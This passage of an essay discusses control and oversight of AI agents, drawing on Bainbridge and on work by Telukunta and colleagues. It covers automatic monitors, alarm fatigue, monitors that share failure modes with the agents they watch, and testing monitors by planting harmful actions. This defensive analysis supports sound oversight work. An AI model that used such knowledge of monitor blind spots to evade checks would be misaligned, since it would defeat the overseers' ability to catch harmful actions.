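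The broader definition has the advantage of including the choice of goals, which someone outside a thermostat's control loop has to make. It also covers gradual losses, such as people becoming worse at making decisions after relying on AI for a long time. This extends Bainbridge's argument about skills from control rooms to society.

The broader definition covers so much that AI is no longer central to it. A farmer whose crop fails in a drought has also lost control under this definition, and the paper accepts that such losses have long existed. The definition also lets whoever sets the goal decide what "plausible" and "reliable" mean, so a company could count as being in control if it stopped expecting to prevent break-ins and aimed only to discover them within a month. The narrower definition is better for finding the fault in a particular loop, because it focuses on what the overseers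 could sense, how long they took and whether they could intervene. The broader one is better for asking whether that loop protects what people care about.

### Monitors that need monitoring

If people are too slow, one answer is to have a machine watch the agents. Telukunta and colleagues cite practitioners who want machines to deal with the variety of agents' behaviour while people set the boundaries and remain responsible for the consequences. Bainbridge had reached part of this conclusion in 1983, when she wrote that failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response.

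An automatic monitor can shorten the inner loop from days to seconds if it can block an action itself. If it only raises an alarm, the delay may shift to the person who checks it. Suppose that agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others produces about 1,010 alarms, of which about ten are real. At two minutes per alarm, one person would need almost 34 hours to check a day's alarms. After a few hundred false alarms, that person is also likely to expect the next one to be false.

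The objection to this proposal is that someone must supervise the monitor too. Telukunta and colleagues call this problem "who governs the governor", and Bainbridge raised the same problem when she asked who notices a broken alarm. A second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. If the second misses half of what the first misses, together they miss 5%. Telukunta and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way. The warning also applies to a monitor built on that model.

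*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of this kind of supervision. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the results. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage and had a second agent, built on a different family of models, check more. They warned that their own checks were small. Even a check of 30 papers that found no mistakes would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. They also warned that different models may still make similar errors.

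Supervising the monitor does not require an endless series of supervisors, because the levels can work at different speeds. A monitor may have to judge an action within a second, while a person can spend a week testing the monitor as it stays unchanged. If the monitor catches all of 300 harmful actions that testers have planted, it probably misses fewer than 1% of actions of that kind.

Testers can plant only the kinds of harmful action they have thought of, just as Bainbridge's trainers could not simulate an unknown fault. Automatic monitors therefore restore the feedback loop for familiar dangers, but people still depend on slower investigation afterwards for unfamiliar ones. Investigating afterwards is acceptable where people can undo the damage, but irrevocable actions need a person's approval first. Bainbridge advised against building processes too fast for such approval if a reliable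 automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.
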